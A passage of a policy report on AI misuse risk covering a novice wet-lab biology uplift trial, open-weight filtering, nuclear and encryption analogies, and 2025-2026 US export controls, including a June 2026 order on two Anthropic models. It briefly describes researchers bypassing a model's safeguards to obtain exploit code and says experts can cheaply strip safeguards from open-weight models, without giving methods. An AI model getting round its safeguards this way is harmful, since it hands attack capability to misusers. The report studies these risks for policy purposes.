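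None of these people had to keep cells alive or work out why an experiment had failed. Earlier laboratory studies were too small to settle whether the advantage would carry over to laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift and another with ten whose results tended to favour AI.

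### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

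The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was one that scientists use to carry genes into cells and isn't known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

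The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology. Participants in this group therefore had roughly the help someone could get from an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Very few participants in either group completed all three.

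| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the last result is statistically significant, and it excludes people who stopped attending.

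The trial had nine successes in total, too few to show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three-quarters in the completion rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

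Other results favoured AI. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, and even the top of the range is well below the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on a computer.

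The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials secretly, and never had to combine their results into one complete project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and had to work alone. A determined group could take a year, divide the work and recruit someone with experience. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

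### Missing skills or bad advice

One explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them things that text couldn't.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate this obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But very few people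 finished all three central tasks, so novices who can learn each basic skill may still be unable to carry out a whole project.

Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Sixty people had requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

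If all 60 had used the right pieces and method and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it suggests that more accurate models could have helped quite a few more people, even if their hands-on skills stayed the same.

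### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give better answers to poorly written questions and no longer make several of the mistakes they found in earlier models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which recent frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. These are good reasons to expect more uplift than in 2025, but measuring the increase would require another trial with novices.

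By early December, no one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that test how well models interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they test the model alone, not whether a beginner can describe a problem to it and act on its advice.

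This gap in the evidence matters because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. An eight-week trial can take half a year to publish, as this one did, and by then an open-weight model may have caught up with the models in the trial.

Even a large increase in uplift wouldn't increase the risk of an attack proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, but a smaller increase in risk makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and time to work without getting caught.

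### Is safer release a third option?

The two sets of experiments make a reasonable case for filtering dangerous biology out of open-weight models. Novices in the trial lost time and failed at tasks partly because the models gave them wrong technical advice. A model that had never learned the relevant biology would probably give more wrong advice, and a novice would struggle to collect the material needed to correct it. A hospital or school could still use the model for almost everything else.

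Filtering protects much less against skilled people. A biologist with some experience of training models could cheaply restore the missing knowledge and then publish the altered model for novices to download. Filtering therefore delays misuse until someone with the skill and the motive does this. Nobody has measured how long that would take for a leading model.

Filtering training data is also poorly suited to limiting a model's hacking skill. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Hacking skill comes with general coding ability, as it did for Mythos Preview, so filtering out the data that teaches it would probably ruin the model for ordinary programmers and defenders.

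Safer release is a partial third option between withholding a model and accepting its misuse. It makes most sense for a model that might help a novice with biology but would add little to an expert's abilities. A safeguard that experts can remove for a few thousand dollars doesn't justify publishing a model that they could use to cause a catastrophe.

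## Historical comparisons with nuclear material, encryption and security tools

Skilled people can still remove the safeguards from any model that developers publish, so keeping a dangerous capability from spreading still means controlling who can get or produce the weights. Governments have tried to contain other technologies. People who favour controls on AI often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine states have, while opponents point to encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s.

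A historical case can prove that something is possible, such as holding back a technology for decades. It can also help explain why a policy worked, and people can then check whether the same reasons apply to AI. It can't establish the odds that the policy would work again, because each case happened only once, under conditions nobody can recreate.

### How nuclear controls work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains a much larger share of the rare form uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Making either takes large industrial plants, so nuclear controls focus on these materials.

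Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that access to this technology depends on passing the inspections, which gives states a reason to cooperate.

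The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. It compares its main method to auditing a bank. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check these reports against each facility's records, then count, weigh and measure the material itself. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved it between visits. Inspectors also wipe dust from surfaces, because tiny traces can reveal work that a state never declared. The agency has just over 275 inspectors, who make more than 3,000 visits a year.

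How often inspectors visit depends on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert this much between inspections (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

The treaty has no enforcement system of its own. If inspectors find a violation, other governments have to decide whether to impose sanctions or use force.

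### How well they worked

Four states had nuclear weapons in 1963, when President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Dozens of others could build a bomb if they chose to, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

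Comparing the nine nuclear-armed states with Kennedy's numbers makes the controls look more successful than they were. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen without one. Three months later, US intelligence agencies secretly concluded that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (Burr, 2012) recounts that they repeated this forecast in October 1964, days after China's first test. The NPT didn't exist yet, so these analysts expected little spread even without it. They also made mistakes, such as judging that Israel's leaders probably hadn't decided to develop nuclear weapons, when the prime minister had already made the basic decisions in 1962.

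Sceptics argue that most states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they didn't want a bomb anyway. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to test this by comparing members with similar countries that hadn't joined. They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far. It also warns that governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so some of the countries may have been less similar than they looked. Of 13 studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

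CSIS says no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea withdrew from the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. But many of the countries that gave up weapons programmes had other reasons too. According to Brookings, Argentina and Brazil ended theirs as they moved from military to civilian rule, while Iraq, Libya and Syria stopped under military or diplomatic pressure.

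Inspectors have also missed a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and may have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA responded by looking for hidden facilities as well as checking declared ones, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The IAEA still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

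The system is now under strain. In May 2026 the third treaty review conference in a row ended without agreement, largely because of a dispute over Iran, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In September the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, said that Iran had allowed no IAEA inspections during the latest reporting period. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities, and the IAEA can no longer account for it.

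### Comparing the properties of nuclear weapons and AI

Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons depends on whether someone is training a new model or copying an existing one.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Training a new frontier model | Copying an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips or more | Storage only, though running a large model takes a server of chips |
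| Detectable facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | Large data centres | None |
| Cost of another copy | The same amount of material again | Another training run for a developer without the weights | Almost nothing |
| Line between civil and military use | Fairly clear | Very unclear | Very unclear |
| Number of actors | Nine states | A small number of developers, mostly companies | Anyone who can get the file |
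| Trend in cost | No comparable fall in the material needed | Falls quickly for a fixed level of ability | Already close to zero |

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain how the line between civil and military use helps nuclear inspectors. A power station can run on uranium enriched far below bomb grade, so a country that enriches uranium much further gives other governments reason to suspect it. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help someone make a nerve agent.

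Klyman and Piliero also point out that companies develop most AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A government that wants to restrain AI therefore has to both negotiate with other governments and control private firms that profit from selling AI widely.

### The best case for the comparison

The comparison with nuclear material works best for training new frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is difficult to make and both take place in facilities that outsiders can detect. One of its examples, a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus next to a nuclear power station, would be hard for a government to hide.

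In one way, chips should be easier to control than uranium. The IAEA says every state probably has some nuclear material on its territory. By contrast, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Inspectors could account for computing much as they account for uranium. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests recording how much computation each training run used, the model's size and type, whether it passed safety tests, and any limits on where and how people can use it.

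Chips are harder to find than nuclear material, however, because they aren't radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a range of views on whether this is a serious problem. The researcher Baker thinks verifying compliance with an AI agreement could be about as manageable as it is with nuclear agreements, if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

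AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes the nuclear system as a cartel of exporters that works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own equivalents. The article still accepts that export controls can delay competitors, and says governments then have to decide how to use the time.

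Controls on nuclear bomb material had gaps and sometimes failed badly, but they made weapons programmes slower, riskier and easier to discover. Controls on training AI models could similarly reduce the number of developers able to produce a dangerous model, even if a few got around them.

AI governance would have to develop much faster, though. Thirteen years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the start of the NPT, and it took another 27 years to approve the Additional Protocol. Ansari notes that the nuclear system still has significant gaps. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks treaties like those for arms control may be too slow for AI.

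### The bomb that keeps getting easier to make

Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, shows why the trend in cost is the most important difference for controls on training. Even if AI matched nuclear weapons in every other way, with a scarce input, visible facilities and a clear line between civil and military use, controls would break down as the amount of the input needed kept falling.

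The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg as the significant quantity for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore says that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be a huge expense for an agency already short of money.

Suppose the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell sixfold each year, which is the central estimate for how fast the computing needed for a given AI capability falls. The threshold would drop from 8 kg to 1.3 kg after one year, 220 grams after two and 37 grams after three. By the same reasoning, inspections would by then have to be 216 times as frequent. Inspectors would also have to visit many places whose plutonium had previously been too little to matter.

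Toner writes that an AI system that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Nothing similar has happened with nuclear weapons, and the IAEA still bases its inspections on figures it published in 1980.

Another difference, according to AI Frontiers, is that even a crude, outdated bomb transforms a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This applies well to national power, since an army with last year's AI is only somewhat weaker than one with this year's. It applies much less well to terrorism, where an old model, like an old bomb, is still dangerous. The cost of misusing AI also keeps falling.

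For models that already exist, the cost of copying matters even more than the cost of training. Someone who steals a model's weights can give them to a million people, whereas someone who steals a bomb needs more plutonium to make another. Force is also much less useful against models. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but no government could destroy every copy of a file on thousands of private computers. Nuclear history therefore gives some support for controlling training and protecting unpublished weights from theft, but almost none for the idea that a model can be contained after its release.

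Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments can still agree on how to behave when they can't contain a technology. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement let both navies keep their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of them. A similar agreement could require governments to report AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The reporting channel that the US and China set up in September 2026 is a small step towards such an agreement. These agreements can reduce the danger from governments, but terrorists wouldn't take part in them.

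### The attempt to control encryption

Encryption software resembles a published AI model more closely than a bomb does, because anyone who has either one can copy it. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government worried that strong encryption would prevent police from listening to criminals' communications.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring "backdoors", hidden ways for officials to read private messages. The government also used a law meant for arms exports to open a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software.

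Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors dropped their case over its export in 1996 without charging anyone. Protesters had meanwhile printed the code for RSA, a common encryption method, on T-shirts, which showed how hard it was for the government to stop the export of code that short.

The restrictions also faced a legal challenge from Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled in his case that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. The government gradually loosened the export restrictions, and in 2000 it lifted most of those that remained.

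Encryption later made online shopping and banking possible. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened a technology that hundreds of millions of people now use to protect themselves. Criminals use it too, but few people today would give up secure banking to make criminals' messages easier to read.

The history of encryption is good evidence that governments struggle to contain software once it is public, and this applies directly to copies of open-weight models. It is much weaker evidence about controls on training, because training a frontier model requires a data centre full of scarce chips, while Phil Zimmermann needed no such hardware to write the encryption program PGP.

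The history of encryption doesn't show that spreading dangerous AI capabilities would be beneficial. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and the government's main fear was that police would lose evidence. A working attack on a power grid could hurt people directly, unlike an encrypted message. The benefits also vary between AI capabilities. Millions of people gain when software companies can find flaws in their own products, but hardly anyone needs step-by-step help to make a dangerous virus.

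Dynamite, which Kapoor and Narayanan mention, could suggest the opposite conclusion from encryption. It was useful too, but terrorists used it widely after its invention, and it helped drive the growth of FBI surveillance. People now fear the same violence and expansion of state power from AI. Comparing AI to encryption assumes that AI is mostly protective, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

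### Tools that find security flaws

For hacking, a closer comparison is the software that security researchers have used for years to find flaws automatically. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of strange or broken inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often indicates a flaw an attacker could use. Another kind, a symbolic execution engine, treats the input as an unknown in an equation and works out which values would lead the program into a dangerous state.

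Automated tools for finding software vulnerabilities can search far more code than any person could, and anyone can download them, including criminals. They still came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because organisations working on defence paid for much of their development, and because defenders could use them more effectively, having better access to their own systems.

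Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted, without government restrictions, to machines that are much better than people at finding flaws. They accept that language models are a real improvement but doubt that the improvement justifies extraordinary measures.

This is a strong argument about finding flaws but a weaker one about exploiting them. When a fuzzer crashes a program, someone with considerable skill usually has to work out why and then write an attack. Claude Mythos Preview did all of this for engineers with no formal security training. Fuzzers mostly made experts more productive, whereas newer AI models also let beginners produce complete attacks. Defenders may still benefit more overall, but because of this difference, we can't conclude that from the history of fuzzers.

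The early internet, with its costly worms, is a more worrying precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset", and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think government action to improve security could plausibly have reduced the harm.

Defenders eventually got much better. Companies began paying outsiders to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems harder to attack, tested their software automatically and distributed fixes more efficiently. None of this required restricting access to computers or the internet. But people suffered the early attacks before these improvements arrived.

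It was tolerable for defences against computer worms to come after the first attack because most victims could clean their computers and carry on, but defences against a pandemic have to be ready beforehand.

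## Attempts to restrict access to AI in 2025 and 2026

Since the start of 2025 the US government has tried to restrict AI directly by controlling model weights, chips, rented computing power and, for 18 days in June 2026, the use of two models running on a company's own service. These attempts give some evidence about how much time a restriction can gain and what drawbacks it has.

### A rule that covered hardly any models

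In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. On a podcast from Lawfare, a website about national security law, the researcher Lennart Heim said that no publicly known model yet met this description.

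Tech Policy Press explains that the rule exempted published weights because nobody can practically contain them. A developer therefore needed permission to send a powerful model's weights to a foreign company, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That August, Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that the White House's Michael Kratsios had suggested the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models. The diffusion rule lasted about four months and covered so few models that it provides little evidence about whether controls on weights work.

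### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block help with hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its product was.

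Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick didn't explain why the order was necessary. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

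Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company was recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Business customers had a similar problem with nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees could be using Fable 5 indirectly if their company had built it into its sales or programming software. Two days after the order, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

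### The disputed security finding

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. If these results are right, the order couldn't have kept this ability from anyone, because Moonshot is a Chinese company and doesn't need an American licence to offer its model.

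Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and officials describe the decision differently. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. In July, a member of Congress asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that CAISI handles such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

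Officials may also have worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was concerned about Anthropic giving the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would explain an order against foreign access better than the bypass does, since any American could use the bypass just as easily.

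The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic accepted that nobody can yet make a model impossible to trick, and thought somebody would probably find a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it argued that Amazon's was narrow. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right.

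### Is using a model an export?

Export law was written for things that cross borders, but when someone abroad uses a closed American model, usually only the questions and answers cross the border.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the second lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreigner in every country.

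Commerce also had to treat using a model as a "release" of its technology. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to apply this to Fable 5, whose users never see its weights, design or source code. Commerce's export office had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the office authority over remote access, which suggests that the office didn't already have that authority.

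Commerce could reply that a rival can distil a model by collecting its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that an expert can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished product, but the rules don't treat sharing that product with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This answer is good if distillation is slow and difficult, but weaker if Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale, as US agencies allege.

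On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Kessler also said that is-informed letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes them fast, but leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

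### Why the order ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. Semafor counted more than 100 approved American institutions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

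By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while other models had similar capabilities. That difficulty may have contributed to the reversal, but Lutnick's stated reason was that the safeguards were now good enough, so the order may have ended because the government had already got what it wanted.

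The June order had no other obvious security benefit. Mythos 5 was already available only to vetted defenders, and they lost access for two weeks while attackers could keep using other companies' models. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which hacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, and there is no evidence that the order delayed it. Foreign governments and companies also learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

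OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 before its public release, which was less disruptive because nobody lost a tool they already relied on. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary such reviews can be after what happened to Anthropic.

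### Chips and other chokepoints

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. It has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to limit China's access to chipmaking machines, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

In November 2026, Commerce extended the controls to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Because officials worry that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand end up elsewhere, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

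Enforcement has been uneven. As of July, the Bureau of Industry and Security hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* laid out two options, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, but rated a middle path as more likely.

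Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments have several places to intervene, and each loses some of its effect after publication:

| Where a government intervenes | What it can slow down | What it misses once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines that make them | Training new frontier models and running many copies | A group that needs only one server |
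| Rented computing | Training by foreign developers without enough chips of their own | Copies on private hardware |
| Unpublished weights | Theft and publication | Every copy made afterwards |
| Websites that host weights | Casual downloading | Copies on foreign sites or passed between users |
| Services that run models for customers | Misuse by customers the service can identify | Anyone running their own copy |

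Chip controls can therefore still limit the scale of misuse, because someone who wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs enough chips to run many copies of a model. They do much less against someone who wants instructions for making one virus.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that policymakers overrate chip controls and should focus on the places where people use models, through identity checks, monitoring and stronger security. This would catch some careless criminals, but not a skilled group running a downloaded model on its own machines, the group most likely to manage a serious attack.

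Chip controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from publishing powerful models. After four years of restrictions, the best of these models are only four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

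### Proposals to ban or license open weights

In summer 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. One idea was to make companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to a Lawfare article. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter, posted by Microsoft (2026), against broad restrictions. The letter argues that American leadership depends on AI spreading throughout the economy, not on any single frontier model. Some signatories also have a financial interest in the matter; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips companies need to run their own models.

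*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or blacklisted their developers over distillation. The American response instead combined bans on government purchases, technical measures against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban on publishing models would bind American developers, who are easy to find, but not the Chinese company Moonshot. A ban on hosting would make Chinese models less convenient to download, but people could still get them from foreign websites. A ban on using them would mostly affect people who obey the law.

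Some of those people are defenders. Another Lawfare article quotes a company that kept up with an attacker by using an open-weight model to do in hours what usually takes days. The company ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send sensitive data elsewhere. The article opposes a ban partly for this reason.

The Atlantic Council recommends regulating "conduct, not code", meaning that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not restrict the models. This is sensible for fraud and most hacking, but it doesn't help much with a pandemic, because punishing the attacker afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

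Licensing is less drastic than a ban because a government could approve most models and block only those that fail a safety test. Özcan and colleagues want the openness of a release to depend on a model's assessed risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. Tech Policy Press also rejects a ban but argues that developers of open-weight models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

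An American licensing law would also face constitutional challenges. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard limits on open releases as a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts rarely accept. They conclude that an agency would need authority from Congress. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

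### Are open releases already ending?

A ban would be unnecessary if developers stopped publishing their best models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* connects this possibility to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments.

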